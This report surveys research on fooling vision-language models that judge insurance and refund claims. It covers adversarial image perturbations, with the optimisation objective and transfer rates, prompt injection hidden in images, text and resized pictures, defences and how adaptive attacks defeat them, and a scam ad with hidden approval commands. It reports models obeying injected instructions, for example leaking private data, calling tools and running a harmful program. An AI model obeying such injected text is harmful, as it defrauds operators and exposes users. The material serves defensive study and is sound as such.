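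In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and colleagues write the attacker's task as an equation. Let s be the original photograph, x the altered one, and t the target, which is whatever the attacker wants the model to perceive. An encoder f turns each of them into a list of numbers, called an encoding. Using several public encoders, f₁ to fₖ, the attacker looks for the x that maximises

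sim(f₁(x), f₁(t)) + … + sim(fₖ(x), fₖ(t))

subject to |xᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

Here ε is the limit, and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two encodings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The attacker wants the picture within the limit of the original whose encodings are closest to the target's. Software searches for it by adjusting all the pixel values thousands of times, each time in the direction that raises the similarity, and undoing any change that goes past the limit. The target can be a phrase instead of a picture, because some encoders give similar encodings to a picture and its caption.

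### Why attacks work on models nobody outside can inspect

This search requires access to an encoder's internals, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their encoders. Attackers therefore build the picture against public encoders, such as the CLIP family, and rely on the attack transferring to the closed models. Many vision-language models are built around an existing encoder like CLIP and may inherit its weaknesses, as Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*.

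Attacks could still transfer to a model whose company trained its own encoder. Zhang and colleagues started with random pixels and altered them to match the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking". The result contained a recognisable figure resembling Musk with a cigarette, along with fragments of the words. The changes seem to add faint features of the target, which any encoder trained on similar pictures could pick up. This is only one picture, but such features would explain why attackers do better when they use several encoders, since the quirks of any single encoder then matter less.

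*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that direct transfer works less well on commercial models because they differ more from the public ones. Jia and colleagues altered 1,000 ordinary pictures towards randomly chosen targets, with a limit of 16/255, and asked six commercial models for a short description of each. They counted an attack as a success if another model judged that the description matched the target's subject. An older attack called AnyAttack succeeded less than 1% of the time on each model, while their own method averaged 75%.

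In August 2026 they repeated the test on newer models, and the attack still worked more than half the time on all of them. Its success rate fell from 70% on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to between 56% and 61% on three versions of GPT-5.6, and from 82% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 76% on Claude Opus 5. It rose from 78% on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Altered images can still fool a model after an ordinary upload. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples from the normal browser versions of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, including a picture of a panda that all three described as a dog. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often the alterations work.

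### Real events called fake, and old shoes preferred to new

Zhang and colleagues tested whether altered pictures could change a model's verdict, rather than just its description. They took eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing and John F. Kennedy's assassination, and altered each to match the phrase "fake news". They then asked six models whether each photograph was authentic, repeating the question five times per picture.

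A second experiment used photographs of ten public figures. Each photograph was altered towards each of the other nine people, giving 90 swaps, and the models were asked who was in the picture. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were left out because they decline to identify people. Both experiments used a limit of 8/255.

| Model | Called a real event fake | Failed to name the real person | Named the attacker's chosen person |
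|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini* | 100% | 84.4% | 22.2% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | – | – |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | – | – |

*Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview for the events, Gemini 3.1 Pro for the people.

Even the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.6, called a real event fake in 15 of 40 trials. Seven of the eight photographs fooled every model at least once. A shop also asks its model whether a picture is authentic, but a dishonest customer wants the model to accept a fake as genuine. Zhang and colleagues produced the opposite mistake, which would hurt an honest claimant if somebody else could alter the picture before the model received it.

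The identity swaps show that stopping a model from recognising something is much easier than making it recognise something else. This probably matters for fraud, because an installer who wants the model to overlook a fault may need only the easier attack, while a customer who wants it to report a nonexistent crack needs the harder one.

The examples closest to a refund claim involve products. Zhang and colleagues showed Grok a new pair of shoes and a worn-out pair, whose photograph they had altered to match Nike Air Jordans, with a limit of 16/255. Grok recommended the worn-out shoes. In a similar test with watches, all the models preferred a $440 Casio to a $50 watch, but they all chose the $50 watch after the researchers altered its photograph to match a Rolex. These are single cases that the researchers set up by hand, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it would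 work.

The same changes can mislead other software. After Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of Donald Trump to match Elon Musk, Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk. Some of the Chinese merchants search online for earlier copies of a buyer's photograph, and they might not find the original if the buyer has altered the copy this way.

### Why safety training doesn't help

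Developers train models to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. Jailbreaks and prompt injections try to make a model act against that training or the operator's instructions, so better training can make them harder to carry out. An adversarial example instead alters the image so that the model receives wrong information about what it shows. If the encoder's output for an intact phone resembles its output for a cracked one, even an honest model will report a crack.

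Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, so that models would see a supplement for pregnant women instead. They then asked six models whether the product was safe to take during pregnancy. Five said yes every time, which would have been the right answer for the supplement. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and gave a warning.

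A rule against answering certain questions can block an attack by accident, as when GPT-5.4 and Claude declined to name people. But this protection was unreliable. When Zhang and colleagues altered a news article about the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki, both models identified its subject as Elon Musk. A shop can't use such a rule because it needs the model to answer questions about the damage.

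### Pushing up a score

Some companies may use a model's score to decide a claim. Wang and colleagues built a test called RobustMLLMJudge to measure how far an altered picture can raise such scores. It covers the three scoring methods they distinguish: the probability of "Yes", narrow questions and an overall rating.

The attacker in this test can change only the picture, not the question, the scoring rule or the text that the picture has to match. A refund customer controls the picture and also writes the covering message. But Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the scoring method, and in their main tests the attacker also has full access to the model. Few customers would know that much, so the results are close to a worst case.

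The first set of tests used 750 generated pictures with written descriptions and scored how well each picture matched its description. In one method, the model is asked whether the figure shows what the text describes, which is close to asking whether a photograph supports a claim. The table gives average results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on a scale from 0 to 100. Where a limit applies, changes to the image stay within 8/255.

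| Change to the picture | Probability of "Yes" | Narrow questions | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (score) | 75.4 | 82.4 | 82.0 |
| Blur | −8.0 | −3.5 | −7.2 |
| Random noise | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| Description laid faintly over the picture | +0.6 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| Encoding moved towards the description | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| Changes that make the model likely to write the description | +11.3 | +2.0 | +2.7 |
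| MGSIA, the researchers' own attack | +13.6 | +14.3 | +11.2 |

Random noise had almost no effect, which is consistent with random changes cancelling each other out. Moving the picture's encoding towards the description also had little effect, perhaps because most of the pictures already matched their descriptions. MGSIA worked better on all three methods. It pushes the model to answer "Yes" to simple questions about what the picture should contain, and moves the model's internal state closer to the state produced by pictures that already score well.

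The scoring method mattered more on the other model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, where MGSIA raised the probability of "Yes" from 63.0 to 98.6 but the overall rating only from 89.2 to 89.9. A shop still can't rely on ratings to resist the attack, because on Qwen it raised them nearly as much as the other scores.

Most of these pictures deserved good scores to begin with, unlike a fraudulent photograph. A second set of tests is more informative because it started with 750 unsafe pictures that a model should score low for safety. On Qwen, MGSIA raised their average rating from 27.9 to 83.3, which would move the average from a fail to a pass if the pass mark were 50.

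But the attack hardly transferred to a commercial model. Images made to fool Qwen raised GPT-5's scores by only 0.02 to 0.70 points out of 100. Wang and colleagues count this as a success, but the change is too small for a shop to notice. Zhang and Jia found much higher success rates, but they attacked several encoders at once and measured whether the model identified a different subject rather than whether its score rose.

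Transfer was much stronger between related models. Pictures made to fool the 7B version of Qwen raised the larger 32B version's probability of answering "Yes" by 11.4 points. They also worked on a safety model that other developers had made by training Qwen further, raising its average score from 34.8 to 61.7. An insurer that trains a public model on its own claims photographs may therefore be vulnerable to the same attack, even if it keeps the finished model secret.

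### What gets in the attacker's way

Because a person who looked at the picture would see an intact phone, the attack is best suited to claims that software settles alone.

The changes may also be visible. Zhang and colleagues say that their attacks tend to leave faint patterns that people can notice in high-resolution pictures, though the researchers did not try to hide these patterns. A lower limit on how much each pixel may change makes the patterns fainter but weakens the attack. At a limit of 4/255, almost none of the identity swaps produced the chosen person. Yet the same limit was enough to make most models prefer a Samsung watch to an Apple Watch that the researchers had altered to match a toy made of candy. There is therefore no single limit below which pictures are safe.

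Models can sometimes notice these patterns too. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT failed to recognise that an original picture and its altered copy showed the same person, even side by side. When the researchers then asked which picture had been altered, all the models chose correctly because of the visible noise. A shop's model would have a harder task, since it would have only one picture and would have to decide whether that picture had been altered at all.

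**Visible text** makes the attack harder. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a news article, the attack failed on every model. It worked when they altered the whole screenshot, but failed again when they asked what the article said about the person. For medicine boxes, they had to raise the limit to 32/255, about 12.5% of the range, because of the text on the boxes. Receipts and invoices are mostly text, so this attack is probably a bigger threat to photographs of damage. But text doesn't always prevent the attack, since most models named Musk as the subject of the article about Ahn even though it gave Ahn's name.

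**Detailed answers** can expose the attack. The worn-out shoes had no visible brand, but Grok mentioned Air Jordans when it recommended them, which might make a buyer suspicious. In some of their examples, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for a one-sentence answer. A customer seeking a refund can't choose what the shop asks the model, so the shop can ask for a full description and compare it with the product it sold. This would catch a model that described the wrong phone. It would help less if the model described the right phone and only the crack was false, because the description would then agree with the claim.

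### Do defences hold up against attackers who know about them?

A defence can look strong only because nobody has tried to get around it. Zhang and colleagues report that researchers evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples in 2017. Later studies they review broke seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and all thirteen in a more recent group. A useful test therefore needs an attacker who knows how the defence works and plans for it.

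*Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, 2026) sorts current defense proposals into three families. Developers can train a model on altered images, adapt it as each image arrives, or change the input without changing the model.

Training on altered pictures is effective, but Fu notes that it needs a lot of computing power and may not work against other kinds of attack. It can also make the model worse at ordinary tasks. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) compares two encoders trained this way with the original encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B. On questions about attacked pictures, accuracy rose from 45% to 69% with one and 70% with the other. On unaltered pictures, it fell from 86% to 79% and 83% respectively, so a shop using either encoder would get less accurate answers about honest claims.

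Cleaning the picture before giving it to the model takes fewer resources. Jia and colleagues tried six methods, including JPEG compression and a filter that smooths each pixel using its neighbours. Without a defence, their attack succeeded 86% of the time on six commercial models. JPEG compression reduced this to 80%, and the best method, a trained cleaning program called DISCO, reduced it to 59%.

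Cleaning works even less well when the attacker expects it. Wang and colleagues first applied compression, blurring and random cropping to pictures from their standard attack, then made new pictures designed to survive them. The table shows how much the attack still raised Qwen's "Yes" score compared with the unaltered pictures.

| Defence | Standard attack | Attack that plans for the defence |
|---|---|---|
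| None | +13.6 | +13.5 |
| JPEG compression | +11.7 | +16.1 |
| Blur | +9.5 | +14.7 |
| Random crop | +4.5 | +12.4 |

Cropping removed two thirds of the gain from the standard attack but hardly any of it from the planned one.

PDA, the defence that Xu and colleagues propose, changes the question instead of the picture. The name stands for paraphrase, decomposition and aggregation:

1. A language model that doesn't receive the picture rewrites the question in several ways.
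2. It splits each version into narrow questions about single visible facts.
3. The vision-language model answers each narrow question, and the system combines the answers and takes a majority vote.

The main tests used five versions with three narrow questions each, for a total of 15 questions per picture. The idea is that an attack built around one question may fail on the others. On LLaVA-1.5-7B with a limit of 2/255, PDA raised accuracy on attacked pictures from 45% to 75%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed at about 87%. With a limit of 8/255, PDA raised accuracy on attacked pictures from 39% to 72%.

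Xu and colleagues tested attackers who knew about the defence, had full access to the model, and designed images to work across many possible rewordings and splits. At worst, PDA's accuracy fell from 75% to 70%. That is a good result by the standards of this field, but these attackers were trying to cause any wrong answer, and a dishonest claimant needs a particular one.

PDA also may not stop an attack on the encoder, because such an attack doesn't depend on the wording of the question. If the encoder's output resembles its output for a cracked phone, all 15 questions may get answers about a cracked phone. PDA improved accuracy by only 2 to 5 percentage points against three attacks built without access to the target model, but those attacks had done little damage, so PDA had less lost accuracy to recover.

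The gains were larger on commercial models. Xu and colleagues altered pictures to fool LLaVA, then sent them to GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and PDA raised accuracy by 5 to 10 points. Some of this gain may be unrelated to the attack. PDA also raised LLaVA's accuracy from 63% to 76% on one set of unaltered pictures, so asking more questions can improve answers even without an attack.

Each picture took 15.5 seconds with PDA, 5.5 seconds with its fastest version, and 4.5 seconds without it. Even the slow version is quick compared with a human review, and a shop can combine it with cleaning. PDA with random changes to the picture scored 80% on the attacked questions, better than either method alone.

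### Has anyone tried this on an insurance claim?

None of the experiments on vision-language models described here used insurance or refund claims. The closest published test is older and concerns health insurance. For *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (2023), researchers trained a classifier to tell benign from malignant tumours in mammograms, and it was right on 97% of the test images. They then altered the mammograms, and Luciano and colleagues report in a separate paper that a small change made the classifier label a benign tumour as malignant, which would entitle the patient to a much larger payment. People couldn't tell the altered image from the original.

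This shows that the attack can work on evidence for a claim, but the target was a specialised classifier that the researchers built themselves from a collection of 116 abnormal images. Luciano and colleagues also suggest, but didn't test, that slightly altered photographs of a car could make an insurer pay for more damage than there is.

It is hard to predict from the other experiments how well the attack would work on a phone or a car, because most of them made the model see a different subject altogether, such as a dog instead of a panda. Adding a crack might be easier, because an intact phone and a cracked one already have similar encodings. Zhang and colleagues found that swaps between people of the same gender worked better than other swaps, which gives some support to this, though they used only ten people. But adding a crack might also be harder, because the attack has to make the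 model see one small detail while keeping the rest of the phone recognisable.

Researchers could test this with the pictures in *FraudBench*. They could alter the photos of undamaged items, using the fakes as targets, and measure the share of these intact items that a model reports as broken.

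## Can instructions inside a submission control the verdict?

A dishonest customer can also leave the picture of the phone unaltered and add words that the shop's model may treat as an instruction from the shop. Such prompt injections often work in laboratory tests. At least one scammer has tried them on an automated reviewer, but nobody has shown that the attempt succeeded.

### Why evidence can pass for an order

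Databases once had a similar problem, because they ran commands that attackers typed into web forms. Programmers learned to enclose visitors' text in markers that stop the database from reading it as code. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Render Before Reading* that this remedy works poorly for language models, which have no fixed grammar to enforce the markers. The model receives the shop's instruction, the customer's message and the picture as tokens in one sequence.

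Ordinary evidence also contains many instructions, such as "pay within 30 days" on an invoice or "replace the bumper" on a mechanic's estimate. The model has to read these as facts about the claim, not as instructions to follow. If it skipped them all, it would miss much of what an invoice or estimate contains.

Models learn to follow instructions during training. Developers first train a model to continue text, then train it further on instructions paired with good responses. Zhang and colleagues compared four open models before and after this second stage. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B carried out 2% of injected text commands before the second stage and 69% after it. When the same commands appeared in an image, the rate rose only from 0% to 5%, probably because nearly all the training instructions were text.

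The same researchers gave six models two harmless instructions that contradicted each other, one as text and one in an image. Each model followed almost any instruction given alone, but when the two conflicted, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the text about twice as often as the image, and Kimi-K2.6 did so about 300 times as often. In a refund claim, instructions in the covering message may therefore be a bigger risk than instructions in the photograph.

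### When does a jailbreak matter?

Approving a refund doesn't break a model's safety rules, so a dishonest customer rarely needs a jailbreak. Jailbreaks matter more when the model can do things besides judge claims. For example, an insurer's chatbot may be able to look up other customers' records or send messages, and a jailbreak could remove the limits on how it uses those abilities.

Some of those rules come from the operator rather than the developer, and an injection may be enough to get past them. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) gave models the personal details of invented people and told the models not to reveal them. The researchers then added a line of text to a scanned document and asked the models a question about the document. Claude Opus 4.7 revealed the targeted detail in 90% of the tests, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 99%.

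The emphasis on text in training makes models worse at refusing harmful requests that arrive in images, which helps jailbreaks. It also makes them less inclined to obey instructions in images, which hinders injections.

### Visible, faint and hidden text

The simplest injection is a line of readable text in the picture. In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, each model answered a question about a document and could also call a tool, such as a function for paying bills, but was supposed to do so only if the user's request required it. The attack succeeded if the model called the tool with exactly the details the researchers had chosen. Earlier attack methods succeeded at most 18% of the time on the three commercial models.

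The researchers did much better with software that rewrote the line after each failure, for up to 1,600 attempts per document. This attack succeeded on 47% of the documents with Claude Opus 4.7, 47% with GPT-5.5 and 85% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the rewriting, a collection of lines that had worked before succeeded on 6%, 6% and 75%. Images made to fool Claude Opus 4.7 also fooled GPT-5.5 20% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 39% of the time.

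These rates don't translate directly into rates for false refunds. A verdict should be easier to manipulate in one respect, because it can be a single word, while a tool call fails if one character is wrong. But it may be harder in another, because the injected line has to change the model's answer to the shop's question, whereas in these tests it only had to make the model do something extra.

Dishonest customers usually send a message as well as a picture, and the two together can be more effective than either alone. Chen and colleagues simulated OpenClaw, an AI assistant that can take actions on its owner's computer, with its standard warnings against injection in place. Injected messages alone never worked on GPT-5.5 and worked 32% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding an altered image raised the rates to 90% and 100%. The researchers then used one such message and image to make a real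 OpenClaw assistant download and run a harmful program.

A person who opened one of these images could see the added line. Attackers can make the line fainter, but this makes the attack less effective on some models. As Chen and colleagues faded the line into the page, their success rate fell to 0% on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but on Gemini 3.1 Pro it was still 77% at the faintest setting.

Older models were easier to fool with faint text. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of up to 64% on GPT-4-turbo, but the model was sent only an image, so there was no user question to compete with the hidden instruction. In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, Zhu (2025) did include a question, asking Llava-Next-72B, an open model, to choose the breed of a cat or dog from four options. It was right 91% of the time on unaltered pictures.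 When Zhu added faint text that changed no pixel value by more than 8/255, the model chose his target breed 38% of the time. In an earlier trial with clearly visible text, the largest open models followed the instruction, while the smaller ones could read it but didn't follow it.

Text can also **appear only after resizing**. When software shrinks a picture, it calculates each new pixel from several old ones, giving some more weight than others. An attacker can exploit this to make a picture that looks harmless at full size but shows text when shrunk. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes successful attacks on Google's Gemini through its website and developer tools, on Google Assistant, and on the AI product Genspark. In one demonstration, the hidden text caused an assistant to send its user's calendar data to an attacker.

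Trail of Bits published demonstrations but no success rates, and an attacker has to tailor the picture to the resizing program. The attack is still a problem for a claims department because an employee who opens the original file will see only the harmless version. The company recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, or showing people the picture that the model receives. An insurer could save that smaller copy with each claim.

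### Do pixel patterns work as commands?

Attackers can also adjust an image's pixels, without adding readable text, to try to make a model write specific words. The method resembles the one used to make a model misclassify a panda as a dog, but it has been much less successful.

Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, explain why some published success rates are misleading. They altered photographs to make four open models mention a chosen phrase, such as a web address, then compared 6,615 answers with the answers to the unaltered photographs. The alterations changed 66.4% of the answers, but only 50 answers (0.76%) contained anything related to the attacker's phrase, and only two contained the phrase itself. Counting every changed answer as a success would have given a rate almost 90 times the 0.76%. The few successes were mostly on screenshots and documents, where a model would normally find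 text to copy.

Patterns built on one model also rarely work as commands on another. Chen and colleagues tried three methods of this kind on their six models. Two never succeeded, and the third succeeded at most 10% of the time. The researchers suggest that it is hard to force one exact answer because a language model has so many possible answers. A classifier with K categories has only K possible outputs, while a language model that chooses from N tokens has Nᴸ possible answers of length L. With 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible answers of ten tokens.

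That explanation is less reassuring for a shop whose model answers only "yes" or "no". The best evidence on short verdicts comes from Wang and colleagues. Their altered pictures raised the "Yes" scores of related open models but barely changed GPT-5's.

Jailbreak images also work less well on models they weren't built for. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, tested an earlier attack, UMK, on a set of harmful requests. It succeeded 98% of the time on the open model it was built for and 20% of the time on five others. Those five complied with 41% of the requests without any attack, so the attack made them less likely to comply.

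Cui and colleagues then built an attack that aims for any answer with the right meaning instead of an exact sentence. It succeeded 71% of the time on the same five models. But FigStep, an older method that writes the harmful request in the picture, reached 67% without an optimised pattern.

On three commercial models, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, the success rate was 32% with the new attack and 20% without an attack. The published percentages imply about 50 requests per model, so the difference is five to seven requests per model. All three models were small and already dated, so the result is weak evidence about the models that companies use now.

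Success also depends heavily on the target model. The jailbreak images in *FORCE* (2025) worked 92% of the time on one open model, InstructBlip, but 11% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2% on Llama-3.2. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) attributes such failures to the projector between the image encoder and the language model, because each model's projector converts visual tokens differently. Attacks built on the projector's output instead of on the image did transfer, but a submitter who can only upload a file has no access to that output. Attacks on what the model perceives may transfer better because they target the image encoder, which is often similar across models.

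### The same command as text and as an image

Written commands are therefore the more practical threat. In a November 2026 study, *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues measured how much it matters whether these commands arrive as text or in an image. They planted commands in 191 documents, each paired with a question, and gave every document to six models twice, once as text and once as page images. They told the models not to trust commands in the documents.

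The planted commands were instructions to append a marker to the answer, put the answer in a particular format, or replace it with a fixed phrase. Replacing the answer is the closest of the three to dictating a verdict. The table shows how often each model followed the commands.

| Model | Append, as text | Append, as image | Replace, as text | Replace, as image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.78% | 5.01% | 98.73% | 77.96% |
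| GPT-5-nano | 77.95% | 0.00% | 29.53% | 1.12% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.46% | 0.00% | 0.93% | 0.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93.97% | 47.27% | 30.57% | 0.24% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.10% | 4.48% | 0.24% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.87% | 0.61% | 3.60% | 0.00% |

All six models obeyed fewer commands in images than in text, but no single command gives a fair picture of a model's weaknesses. Judged only by the appending commands, Qwen looks fairly safe with images and Gemini looks dangerous, but the replacement commands reverse this. Haiku 5.5 obeyed no commands in images and few in text. Most of the six are small, cheap models of the kind a shop might choose to handle refunds of a few dollars.

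The near-zero replacement rates may understate the risk for claims. In the main test, the replacement phrase was an announcement that an attack had taken place, so it made no sense as an answer. GPT-5-nano and Gemini did just as well in a later test with ordinary phrases. But a false verdict that fits the shop's question, such as "the screen is cracked", could be harder to resist than an unrelated phrase.

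The protection also depends on how the page looks. Larger type and sharper pages each raised the rate at which Qwen followed the replacement command by more than 25 percentage points. An operator could make pages blurrier to reduce this risk, but Qwen answered honest questions less accurately on blurrier pages.

Liu and colleagues also allowed the attacker several tries. They wrote 16 versions of each command, ranked them on 30 documents and tried the best ones on 60 others. An attack counted as successful if any version worked. With one try, Qwen obeyed the appending command 37 percentage points less often in images than in text. With eight tries, the gap shrank to 3 points. Gemini followed the same pattern for appending and formatting, but it continued to resist replacement in images. GPT-5-nano still obeyed every kind of command less often in images than in text. The researchers didn't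 run this test on Haiku 5.5, so its perfect record with images doesn't show whether it would resist repeated tries.

### Reading a command without following it

A model might ignore a command in an image only because it can't read the text. Liu and colleagues checked this by asking models to copy out the planted passage and, separately, to identify the request in it. GPT-5-nano copied out 52% of the appending commands in images and correctly identified the request in 64%, but it obeyed none of them. Gemini scored 91% on both tasks and obeyed 38% of the commands.

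They also ran text-recognition software on the page images and gave Qwen the resulting text. Qwen obeyed 42% of the appending and formatting commands in these transcripts, even though the transcripts contained mistakes, compared with 71% in the original text and 1% in the images. Expense and insurance software often extracts the text from a receipt or invoice first. If it then passes that text to a model, the model may obey a command that it would have ignored in the image.

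The user's permission also changed the result. With the same page, Gemini rarely obeyed commands in images until the user allowed it to, and then it always did. A shop that tells its model to "follow any notes in the document", perhaps to help it handle handwritten corrections, could give the same permission by accident.

It may also be hard to remove a command after the image encoder has processed the page. In Qwen, the researchers stopped the rest of the model from using the tokens at the command's position. The model then stopped following commands given as text, but it followed commands in images almost as often as before. The encoder had already spread the command to tokens elsewhere on the page, and only blocking the whole page worked. Operators should therefore cover a suspicious line in the image before the encoder processes it.

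### Defences against injected instructions

Zhang and colleagues used the difference between text and images to build a defence called Pictionary. It converts all untrusted text into images before the model receives it, but leaves the operator's instructions as text. In one test with a fixed set of attacks, this cut the attacks' success rate from 75% to 0% on GPT-5.4 mini and from 98% to 55% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

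The researchers then attacked the defence with two automated methods and paid seven experts to spend a total of 144 hours trying to break it. They counted a task as compromised if any of the attacks found worked on it. On Claude Haiku 4.5, Pictionary still cut the share of compromised tasks from 98% to 10%. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it cut the share only from 100% to 98%. The rates for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were already below 20% without Pictionary, which lowered each by only about two percentage points.

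A shop could use Pictionary for a customer's message or an emailed invoice, but it doesn't help with a photograph or a scanned document, where the command is already in an image. It can also cause mistakes in order numbers and other strings where every character matters. The protection may not last, because further training could weaken it. When Zhang and colleagues trained three open models to follow harmless instructions in images, the models became 13 to 19 percentage points more likely to obey injected ones. Training models to operate computers from screenshots could unintentionally have the same effect.

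Chen and colleagues tested several simple defences against their tool-calling attack, which delivers commands through images. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded against some of these defences.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Tell the model to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Shrink the image and enlarge it again | 4% | 25% | 57% |
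| Add a transcript, with suspected commands removed and a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Add a full transcript, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

No defence worked well on all three models. Shrinking the image and enlarging it again helped most on GPT-5.5, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time on Gemini. The researchers also designed the images to attack undefended models, so an attacker who knew about a defence would probably do better, as Wang and colleagues did when they planned for image cropping.

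Adding a transcript helped in Chen and colleagues' study, whereas Liu and colleagues found that Qwen obeyed transcripts far more often than images. This may be because Chen and colleagues supplied both the page and the transcript and marked the transcript as untrusted, while Liu and colleagues replaced the page with the transcript. The studies also used different models. A company that already uses text recognition should at least label the transcript as untrusted, then test whether the label works on its own model.

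*AVERT* (2026) proposes a defence against pixel patterns rather than written commands. Across four models and four sets of attacks, the defence balanced protection and usefulness better than two alternatives, cleaning the image and hiding some of its tokens. Because these patterns rarely work on unfamiliar models, it is most relevant to companies that use an open model, which an attacker can download and study.

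The choice of model may matter more than any of these measures. With no defence added, Zhang and colleagues' fixed text attacks succeeded 0% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 5% on Claude Opus 4.7, but 98% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 100% on Grok 4.3. Even the best models aren't immune, so an operator may also want to separate reading the evidence from deciding the claim.

### A scam advertisement with hidden commands

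The best-documented attempt to manipulate a real reviewer targeted AI systems that check advertisements. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a web page that sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page's code contained hidden instructions for any such system to approve it. The team found 24 injection attempts on one page, many of them the same request hidden in different ways.

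Much like a dishonest claimant, the scammer wanted an automated reviewer to approve something it should reject. But the commands were in the page's code, not in a photograph. Unit 42 calls the case a real attack but says it knows of no confirmed success against an advertisement reviewer in actual use. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks and so has an interest in publicising them.

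The team found other injections on the web, including hidden text on a personal site telling AI recruiters that the site's owner was extremely qualified. Many were less serious. The most common aim, at 29%, was to make a model produce irrelevant output, and 9.5% tried to get past AI content moderation. These figures count attempts the company detected, so they don't show how many worked.

None of this shows that insurers have lost large sums to prompt injection, which would take a named case or a traceable source to establish. The fraud figures from Aviva and Verisk don't show it either, because they cover exaggerated claims and altered photographs and documents, not instructions to a model. Successful injections could have gone unnoticed, since the insurer's records would show only an approved claim. But unlike a staged photograph, an injected command usually leaves words in the file. An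 insurer that keeps its submissions could search old claims for text addressed to an AI system, which an honest customer would have little reason to write.

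## Does the model check the picture or believe the story?

A homeowner tells an insurer that a pipe burst in their kitchen on Tuesday, and sends a photograph of their cousin's kitchen, taken when it flooded last year. The photograph is genuine and unedited, and it contains no hidden commands.

Researchers call this an out-of-context image. According to *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), such images are now the largest category of visual misinformation that professional fact-checkers handle. They take almost no effort to make, since only the accompanying text is false.

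### What one photograph can't settle

The photograph is good evidence that a kitchen flooded, but the insurer also needs to know whose kitchen it is, when it flooded and what caused it. The photograph doesn't show any of these, because fitted kitchens look alike, a flood looks the same in any year, and a burst pipe, an overflowing sink and a garden hose can leave the same puddle. It also doesn't show the rest of the house, which may be dry.

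The homeowner also chooses the frame. A close-up of wet floorboards leaves out the hose, the cousin's family photos and the undamaged cupboards. It also fits more stories than a wide shot does, which makes it weaker evidence. A photograph supports a claim only to the extent that honest claimants are more likely than dishonest ones to be able to supply it:

odds after the photograph = odds before × P(photograph | claim true) / P(photograph | claim false)

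Suppose nine in ten flood claims are true, so the odds that a claim is true are 9 to 1. If every honest claimant can supply a certain kind of picture but only half of the dishonest ones can, the odds for a claim with that picture rise to 18 to 1. If every dishonest claimant can supply one too, the odds stay at 9 to 1, however convincing the picture looks. A dishonest claimant can get a close-up from any wet floor, but would find it harder to get a wide shot of their own furniture standing in water.

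An auditor that has only the photograph of the cousin's kitchen should answer that it can't tell whether the story is true. Most experiments test an easier case, in which the picture contradicts the text and the model could find the truth by looking. A model that accepts the text even then is unlikely to flag a story that fits the picture.

### When the text contradicts the picture

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-SystemOneBias*, tested eight "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. In a factory inspection task, the models received a photograph of a product and one of a normal example, and had to say whether the first product had a defect. The researchers then added one false sentence about what the picture showed. It led the models to the wrong answer in 43% of the inspections they had got right without it. The same trick worked 17% of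 the time when models judged whether images broke a safety policy, and 8% when they identified types of document.

When Li and colleagues asked about each false statement separately, as a yes-or-no question, the decision models rejected 86% of them. But when the task included the statements, these models still had an error rate of 26%, and five general-purpose models had an error rate of 42%. This suggests that much of the problem lies in how models use the text, rather than in their ability to recognize what is in the picture.

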